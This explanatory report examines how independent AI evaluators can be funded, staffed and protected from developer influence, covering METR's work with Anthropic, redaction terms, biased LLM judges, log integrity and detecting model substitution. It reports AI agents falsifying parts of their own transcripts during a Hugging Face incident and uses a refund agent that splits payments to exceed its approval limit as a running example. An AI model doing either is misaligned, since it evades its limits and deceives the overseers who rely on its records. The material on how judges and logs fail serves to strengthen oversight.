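| Core verification | Tests by assigned labs | The planned test of 300 claims |
| Protected reserve | Replication, incident response and retests | A second lab's rerun after passengers report split payments |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Time-limited grants for proficiency tests, reusable methods, training and better access to information | A stock of test claims that any lab can use |
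| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings | Yearly figures on how often refund agents exceed their limits |
| Administration and oversight | The registry, assignments, security, audits, appeals and performance reviews | A ruling on the supplier's objection to its assigned lab |

The reserve is the most valuable part of the plan, because neither the companies nor the original lab could veto its use. Without it, someone who doubted a favourable report would have to find money to repeat the test, and the supplier would have no reason to pay for a repeat.

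Labs would bid for a job by submitting detailed test plans. A committee would reject bids that fell short on method, security, expertise or staffing before comparing prices. Its members would serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest. If several labs qualified, they could take turns or compete. The chosen lab would receive payment in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over its evidence and submitting the final assessment. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Because the administrator would pay for completed work, it would not need to see the findings.

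This would remove most of the supplier's power over the lab. If the lab failed the refund agent for splitting a payment, the supplier could not withhold the fee or hire a more lenient lab for the next update. But the lab would now have to please the committee, which might come to prefer labs that caused no disputes. Choosing at random among the qualified bidders, much as the Gujarat researchers did among certified auditors, would leave less room for favouritism.

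Developers could also weaken the fund itself. If three of them supplied most of its income, they would share a strong interest in lobbying for lower fees or a shorter list of systems to test. An underfunded fund would pay for fewer tests and have no reserve, even if every assignment were fair.

Under the plan, quality reviews would partly determine which labs get future assignments, but labs would not be paid for accuracy. That is sensible for tests with no agreed right answer, but a fund could start paying for accuracy now in refund tests, which do have one.

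### How good the precedents are

No existing institution does all of this, and each of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite supports only part of the plan. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, is the best precedent for collecting the money. The law requires companies to pay the PCAOB's fees, the PCAOB can take legal action against those that do not, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget. But the fees fund only the supervision of auditors, and each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

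Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer on who chooses the reviewer. It can require an independent review of a financial firm by what it calls a skilled person. The firm pays whether it or the regulator appoints the reviewer. When the regulator does, the firm pays for a reviewer it did not choose, which the pooled fund would make routine.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, shows that industry money can support credible research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. But carmakers have less to gain from influencing a general study of exhaust fumes than a supplier has from influencing a verdict on its only product.

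Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is more of a cautionary example. Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. An AI developer could fund a lab generously for six years in the same way and still leave it worried about its funding after that.

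The Gujarat trial combined assigned auditors, central payment and checks on the auditors' work, so it tested more of the plan than any of these institutions did. However, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so we can't tell from the trial whether companies would accept a compulsory levy. When Duflo and her colleagues published the results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Even after the accounting scandals that led to the PCAOB, Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had spoken in favour of it.

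### What the tests cost

The size of the fund would depend mostly on what it tested. For the refund agent, 3,000 runs at an assumed $2 each for model use would cost $6,000. Two engineers and a reviewer working for six weeks, at an assumed $4,000 a week each, would cost $72,000. The whole test would therefore cost about $80,000, nearly all of it for staff.

Searching for rare misbehaviour in a frontier model is far more expensive. At the same $2 per run, the 300,000 runs needed to look for a one-in-10,000 behaviour across ten checkpoints would cost $600,000, and a run in which an agent works on a hacking task for hours costs much more than $2. Investigating a serious incident can cost more still. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of time on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $6 million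 to $9 million before salaries, roughly a tenth of what METR raised in its record half-year. Even a well-funded nonprofit could not afford many such investigations at full price.

### Free credits

Developers often cover part of this cost by giving evaluators free use of their models. In March, thieves took $600,000 worth of credits from METR, which says the developer had provided the credits for free. The Stack reports that METR did not notice the theft because it had free access to the models.

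Free credits from a developer make a lab dependent even though it never receives a payment. Suppose a nonprofit uses $3 million worth of free credits a year and has a cash budget of $6 million. Its accounts show no income from developers, so it can truthfully say that it takes no money from them. But if a developer ended the credits after a harsh report, the lab would have to cut its other spending in half to pay for them, or run far fewer tests. The developer could do this without threatening anyone, by letting the grant expire or by approving a smaller one and blaming a shortage of computing capacity.

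Free credits can also skew what a lab studies. If one developer gives many credits and another charges full price, the lab will probably test the first developer's models more thoroughly and find more faults in them. Readers who compare the two reports might conclude that the more open company has the worse model.

None of this shows that credits have softened METR's findings, and its report on the Hugging Face incident was unflattering to OpenAI. Refusing credits would also be a poor solution. Factories don't charge safety inspectors for entry, and a lab that had to pay the developer for every run would be giving money to the company it was examining and would gather less evidence.

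A better solution is to oblige the developer to provide the credits. Before testing begins, it could commit to a fixed amount of model use for the whole assessment, which it could not reduce after seeing early results. The lab would publish what the credits would have cost at ordinary prices. In a pooled scheme, companies could owe the fund model use as well as money, and the administrator would pass the model use on to the assigned lab. The lab should also record its usage as if it were paying, which might have exposed the March theft sooner.

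### Labs that lack the expertise

Developers reasonably fear that an assigned lab won't understand their systems. A lab that knows airline payments well could waste weeks testing a model's hacking ability and still give false reassurance. Random assignment suited Gujarat because any certified auditor could take a standard set of readings, but AI tests vary much more.

Kalkar and colleagues propose matching labs to jobs and letting a company challenge an assignment if it can document a conflict of interest or a gap in the lab's qualifications. The company could not propose the replacement. Some developers would still use challenges to wear down labs they disliked, so the scheme's administrator should publish each challenge and its outcome.

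Matching takes the choice of lab away from the company, but it does not help if only one or two labs are qualified, because the fund then has little choice either and can hardly threaten to send the work elsewhere. The account for new entrants is meant to fix this over time, though training a team to test frontier models could take years. Until then, the fund could assign an experienced lab together with a newer one that checks part of its work. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that might apply for such grants, but more labs are needed whoever benefits.

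Changing labs too often also wastes what they have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, longer assignments may work better than yearly ones. For example, a lab could test the refund agent for three years, and neither the supplier nor the lab could end the arrangement early without the administrator's consent. The lab would have time to learn the booking system and would not need to please the supplier to have its contract renewed.

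### The burden on small firms

Fees could hurt small companies badly. An $80,000 test would cost a start-up with annual sales of $2 million 4 per cent of its revenue, but a supplier with sales of $1 billion only 0.008 per cent. Large developers could easily absorb a flat fee and might even welcome it if it drove smaller rivals out.

Illinois avoids this problem with its $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold is defensible for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because training such a model takes a great deal of money. Revenue is a much worse guide to the harm an agent can do in ordinary use. A start-up with ten employees could sell a refund agent to several airlines, and the agent's mistakes would cost passengers as much as those of a larger supplier's agent.

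Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale of fees, borrowing from the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay for safety programmes in textile and garment factories. They also want fees to reflect how much work each assessment takes. These two aims conflict when a small company with little revenue builds a complicated agent that is expensive to test.

The fund could resolve the conflict by basing each company's yearly contribution on its revenue and the amount of testing on risk. Large companies would then subsidise tests of small companies' agents, and they would object, with some justification, to paying for checks on their competitors' products. A modest extra charge for each retest would partly answer that complaint, because a start-up with free retests would have little reason to find its own mistakes before sending the lab another version.

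## Staff ties and control over what is published

A lab with guaranteed funding can still favour a developer if the people who run its tests have investments, job prospects or friends there. Suppose the engineer who designs the split-payment test owns shares in the refund agent's supplier. She decides whether $300 followed by $150 counts as one payment, whether a crashed run counts as a failure and how to word the summary. She could slightly favour the supplier each time without noticing, and a reviewer might find every decision reasonable.

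### Shares, jobs and repairs

Shareholdings are the easiest tie to deal with. A lab can forbid its staff to own shares in any developer it tests and ask them to declare any shares their partners own. Former employees of private developers may hold shares they cannot freely sell. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the person takes no part in testing that developer. Recusal should also cover tests of rivals, since a shareholder may gain when a competitor gets a bad report.

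Recusal works less well for ties from past jobs, because people who know how to test the most capable models have often worked for the companies that build them. If three of a lab's five specialists came from the same developer, recusal leaves two to design the test, run it and review each other's work. Recusal also doesn't remove a person's influence over colleagues who stay on the test, since a junior tester knows that her director decides on her promotion even if the director is recused.

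Developers pay far more than nonprofits or governments, so a tester who hopes to join one may avoid annoying it. She might instead hunt for faults to show how good she is. A cooling-off period bars her for a set time, such as a year, from working for a developer whose agents she has tested. It doesn't stop her joining the developer's main investor, and a long one may put good people off testing. A private lab may also struggle to enforce one in California, where METR and several leading developers are based, because the state generally voids contracts that restrict where people can work after leaving a job. Legislators would probably have to write the rule into law.

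Under rotation, a lab reassigns each tester to another developer after a set time, before she comes to think of the current developer's engineers as her own team. With each move, the lab loses some of what she has learned about the system she was testing. Rotation also does little if the field is so small that she already knows the next developer's engineers.

Kalkar and colleagues' ban on selling repairs to the companies a lab assesses also removes the temptation to go easy on a fault the lab was paid to fix. But a ban on repairs alone would not cover other kinds of business. Accenture, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring its models to other companies, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy even if it doesn't repair Claude.

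### The case against METR

These rules mostly cover ties that a lab can list on a form. Friendship is harder to declare that way, and it is central to the best-known attack on METR's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators such as METR and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not.

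METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges cites the social ties and argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that the same standard would probably exclude METR.

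Gyges also criticises METR's size and funding. METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free model use (tokens) worth a great deal. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving paid for. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

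Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. This is the strongest objection, though Gyges ranks it as the least serious, because it would apply even if staff at METR and Anthropic had no personal ties. The objection about size matters less, because a small team can still find important faults, as one METR employee did when testing Anthropic's monitoring system for three weeks. The donor argument is the weakest, because a grant that passes through two organisations gives Anthropic little control over what METR writes.

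METR concedes some of the facts, stating on its website that developers have given it access and tokens. But its published work is hard to reconcile with the idea that it protects Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

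METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, citing its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a reviewer trying to please the company would be unlikely to do, even if the verdict was the one Anthropic wanted. METR expected the company to revise the report in response.

METR and Gyges also disagree less than the tone of the critique suggests. METR had already said that it did not mean to claim it provides meaningful oversight, and Amodei, not METR, compared evaluators with bank supervisors. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. That would be cheap, and the firm could report how many staff had close ties to each developer without naming anyone.

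### When everyone shares one outlook

A conflict-of-interest review would miss beliefs that evaluators share with developers. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on catastrophic AI risk. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) describes Anthropic, METR and their funders as an "ideological monoculture" whose members move between the same organisations.

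It is unclear which way such an outlook would bias a report. People who fear AI are more likely to exaggerate a danger than to excuse a developer. Bass answers that alarming reports also help the developer by making its models look powerful. This argument is too broad, because under it both reassuring and alarming reports would be evidence of bias.

A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. If evaluators and developers agree on which risks matter, they may both neglect the others without noticing. A team that thinks mainly about AI escaping human control may never ask whether a refund agent rejects more claims from passengers who write poor English. Evaluators and developers may also interpret ambiguous evidence the same way, which makes their agreement less informative.

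Recusal can't fix this, because the lab would have to recuse everyone. Cooling-off periods and rotation don't help either. A lab could instead ask a knowledgeable sceptic to read the test plan and say in advance which results would change her mind. Publishing disagreements within the team also helps. METR did this in its November assessment of Anthropic, where it said that most of the team, but not all, agreed with the main conclusion.

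### Bank examiners have powers that evaluators lack

Amodei's banking comparison is useful mainly for showing what is missing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps resident examiners inside the largest ones, and the banks cannot send them away. The examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. The agency can also order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives.

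METR has no power over Anthropic comparable to a regulator's power over a bank. Gyges writes that bank regulators will send bank employees to prison for doing the wrong thing, which is an exaggeration because that takes a prosecutor and a court. If Anthropic refuses to give METR a document, METR can complain publicly or leave.

Bank examiners also work under stricter personal rules. With some exceptions, they may not own shares in banks or borrow from the ones they examine. The agency generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after five years. Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

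Congress introduced that waiting period in 2004, after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. A Senate investigation had found that the lead examiner at Riggs advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering and later took a job there. This is the classic form of capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the company it is supposed to supervise.

Capture can also happen without a job offer. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision from the finance professor David Beim, who found that its staff deferred too much to banks. Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her after about seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding,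 and a court threw out her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and in 2014 journalists released extracts in which some supervisors were reluctant to confront the bank.

Examiners can miss a lot even when they have not been captured by the firm they oversee. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of examiners on site in 2012, when a single trading unit lost more than $6 billion.

Legal powers would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. They would do much less about friendship between examiners and the people they examine, which probably grows the longer an examiner stays. METR's embedded staff face much the same pressure to get along with their hosts, but without the legal powers or the statutory waiting period.

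### The Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what embedded evaluation needs in order to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- No developer should own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest.
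- Developers should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the developer's board. Developers may remove information only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
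- Developers should not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering findings. That includes lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter is a good starting point and would exclude some existing arrangements. On a strict reading, Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic breaks the condition on other business, although the letter does not define "significant". The condition on different viewpoints is the best answer so far to the complaint about a shared outlook, because developers would meet it by bringing in people who disagree.

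The letter is weaker on careers and friendships. It calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts, but doesn't mention cooling-off periods or rotation. Several signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, work for evaluators, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR, and would be subject to such rules. The letter also doesn't specify who decides whether an interest in intellectual property is "critical", a question that became important within two months.

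### Veto, redaction and delay

A lab is of little use to the public if the developer can control what it publishes, however independent the lab's staff are. Suppose the lab finds that the refund agent split payments in 12 of 300 runs. If the developer has a veto, it can stop the report, and the airline may never hear about the problem. With a right of redaction, the developer can remove "12 of 300" and leave a sentence saying that the agent sometimes exceeds its limit. With a right to delay publication, it can withhold the report until the airline has signed the contract.

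The lab's best protection is a right to describe what the supplier removed. If the lab can write that the supplier deleted the failure rate and that the lab's conclusion depends on it, the airline knows to ask for it. Otherwise, the airline may think the lab never measured the rate.

The terms that developers have agreed with evaluators differ a good deal, even at the same company:

| Arrangement | What the developer can do |
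|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, announced in October 2026 | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings, but not veto the report |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information |
| OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
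| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Redact only to protect listed interests, within a time limit |

In the review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that, after the company commented, they made minor changes, mostly to wording, but none to their conclusions. They began the review before Anthropic announced its October terms and expected later work to have different terms.

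Those October terms dropped the veto. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot block METR from publishing its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's assessors can also publish independently. As written, though, OpenAI's right to remove "confidential" information is broader than Anthropic's under its October terms, because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential. OpenAI can ask for a delay, and the assessor may refuse, but refusing will be uncomfortable for one that hopes for a second contract. Apollo Research also faces limits on publishing what employees tell it.

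### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most important test of such terms so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

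METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Recusal would have been safer, but it would have left a very small team one person short. Few companies disclose this much about their own auditors.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Publication rights don't help in such a case because the evaluator has no findings to publish.

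Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

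Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which lies outside the interval. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

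METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Brinsa mentions one researcher who said in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR rightly treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

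### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which included most of METR's key evidence. But METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and say whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. A table lists the subjects METR could not discuss fully, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

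The right to remove any non-public information is much wider than the right Anthropic kept under its October terms, which was to redact certain sensitive findings. An earlier agreement probably governed this assessment, since METR started work two months before the company announced those terms. But the work continued for two weeks after the announcement and the report appeared three weeks after it, so Anthropic could have chosen to apply the narrower standard. Until METR publishes a major assessment with only narrow redactions, outsiders can't tell how much difference the new terms have made.

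Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found ways to speed up its research, publishing them would help competitors, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI should not want every developer to adopt them at once. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so the company had a stake in its own decision. Many of the subjects it removed bear directly on whether AI progress will keep accelerating, which is what the public most needs to know.

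Evaluators also don't usually have the job of testing a developer's reasons for withholding evidence. In its review of the February report, which relied heavily on non-public evidence, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in September that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement. Six weeks later, METR told its readers that they were relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

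### What a reader can still conclude

Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has probably sped up. METR's alternative analyses all gave a figure above 1, though a figure of 1.1 would mean progress is only slightly faster than before. The case depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better ones.) Anthropic supplied the scores for the unreleased models, so this evidence requires some trust in its data.

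The factor of two is a judgement based on those scores and on evidence readers cannot see. Readers can reasonably treat it as the best available estimate, because METR had the access and described its doubts in detail. Its staff also had no obvious wish to reach that figure. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which slightly weakens the suspicion that a shared outlook produced the result.

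The estimate that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration deserves less weight, because METR called it substantially uncertain and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. Readers are least able to check this claim, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and they know only that a few well-informed people looked for some and saw none.

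Even so, the public learned something that Anthropic had not told it. In August the company's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and describing it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

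These are not the findings of a captured evaluator, but their release depended on METR choosing to publish them and Anthropic not removing them. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer under more pressure might have redacted the 1.97 figure as well.

Anthropic could let others check METR's judgement without revealing its own methods to competitors. A second evaluator, with different funders and a different outlook, could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether it agreed with the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic could also agree to release the removed passages after two years, when most of the technical details would be out of date. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for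 the full version. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent, and members of Congress could read the evidence in private.

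## When the lab relies on the developer's tools and evidence

A lab can have secure funding, unconnected staff and full publication rights and still depend on the developer to carry out its tests. Financial auditors rarely depend on clients in this way, because they use their own judgement to check the books. The lab testing the refund agent may grade it with a model from the company that built the agent's own model, run the test on the developer's machines and read logs that the agent wrote. If the grading model misses the same errors as the agent, or the logs are false, an honest lab can publish a wrong result without noticing.

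### Graders that make the same mistakes

Suppose the lab uses two judge models to check whether the agent misled passengers, and each misses 20 per cent of the failures. If p is each judge's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a failure is p² + ρp(1 − p). That chance is 4 per cent if the errors are independent, 12 per cent if their correlation is 0.5, and 20 per cent if they coincide completely, in which case the second judge catches no failures that the first one missed.

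Measured correlations between judges' errors are well above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the set of items. By the formula that discounts repeated runs of a task, nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). On one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The best single judge did about as well as the panel's majority vote on that set and better on the other two.

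Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so judges may make the same errors less often on a clear question, such as whether a supervisor approved a payment. But models can also share errors on questions with a right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent.

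Adding a second judge from another vendor may help less than a lab would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models assess fixed claims and read their verdicts from their internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Each judge's own accuracy mattered more than its family. Using more accurate judges does not fully solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more closely correlated.

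Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The lab asks each judge about a statement and its opposite, such as "a supervisor approved the second payment" and "no supervisor approved the second payment". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30 to 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch errors when both judges consistently give the same wrong answer.

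### Judges that favour their own family

Judge models also tend to be lenient towards models like themselves. This is hard to measure because a judge from the Qwen family may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore compared how judges from four open families rated the same answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests that judges favour writing that resembles their own. That would explain why, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

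Language models used as judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are strict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass an answer that failed a requirement if they had written it. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

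The study closest to the refund test is *GAUGE* by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), which compared judges' scores for simulated customer-service agents, including airline agents, with whether the agents had completed their tasks. Relative to a GPT-5.5 judge, a Claude Opus 4.8 judge gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The Claude judge still ranked the 25 agent configurations in nearly the right order. When two agents were almost equally good, however, it scored the worse one higher 31 per cent of the time, and averaging four judges did not change this error rate. Such a judge would be adequate for an airline choosing between a very good agent and a poor one, but not for an airline with a fixed pass mark, because the extra 0.75 points might lift a failing agent over it.

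The size of the bias varies. All four judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) favoured service agents from their own family, but GPT-5's bias was much smaller than the others'. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind. A lab should therefore measure its own judge's bias by having people grade a random sample of the same runs.

The lab should also use scripts for whatever they can check, because scripts are not biased towards any vendor. When it needs a judge model, it should give the model the records as well as the conversation. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, 40 per cent of all conversations ended in failure. Among those accepted by a judge that saw the agent's actions and was told to assess whether the agent had resolved the task, 20 per cent had failed.

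A lab that gets free model credits from a developer may be tempted to use that developer's model as its judge. This introduces bias, and the developer could change or withdraw the judge between tests. The developer can't do this to an open model that the lab runs on its own machines, though an open model may be a less accurate judge.

### What a log proves

A script that checks payments is only as reliable as the records it reads. If those records come from the agent's account of its work, they show only what the agent wrote. During the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of some of their own transcripts.

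A log kept automatically by the supplier's servers is better, because the agent normally cannot edit it. The supplier's staff and the company that hosts the servers still can. To expose later changes, the logging software can sign each entry and regularly send an outside party a hash of the log, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone then changes a recorded payment from $450 to $300, the log no longer matches the code. This does not prevent the supplier from recording a false amount when the entry is first written.

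Preventing that takes special hardware. Some chips can run software in a sealed area and sign a statement of which code ran there, a process called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way, so that outsiders can verify the results without seeing the developer's model. The lab then has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

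For the refund agent, checking records held elsewhere is a simpler safeguard than signing logs. Once the agent is in service, its payments also appear in the records of the airline's bank, which neither the agent nor the supplier can edit. If the supplier's log shows one payment and the bank's records show two, the lab has found a problem. But the bank has no record of which emails the agent read or what it wrote in its reasoning. For those, the lab usually depends on the supplier's logs, so they are worth signing.

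A log can be authentic but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit of about 8 megabytes. A signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would cover only the beginning of the page. The paper therefore recommends that each important record state whether the recording finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. For example, a complete log of the refund agent's card payments might omit travel vouchers that the agent issued through another tool.

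### Checking which model customers receive

Even with perfect records, the lab may have tested a different model from the one that handles the airline's claims. Customers ask for a model by name and cannot see which one runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the model's weights less precisely or giving it less time to reason. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the reference version. A lab's results for the reference version might not have applied to those 11, though the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

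The cheapest way to check whether the lab's test copy matches the customers' service is to compare their outputs. The lab asks both the same question many times and compares how often each answer comes up. *One Token Is Enough* keeps the cost very low by using everyday questions with answers of a single token (a word or part of one).

This works less well if the provider swaps the model only some of the time. If one request in ten goes to a cheaper model, about 20 of 200 answers will come from it, and the variation in settings among honest providers can hide the difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) tells substitution apart from changed settings by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method needs the claimed model's own probabilities,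 so for a closed model the lab would need the developer's help. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites work that found that tests based only on outputs don't reliably detect subtle substitutions.

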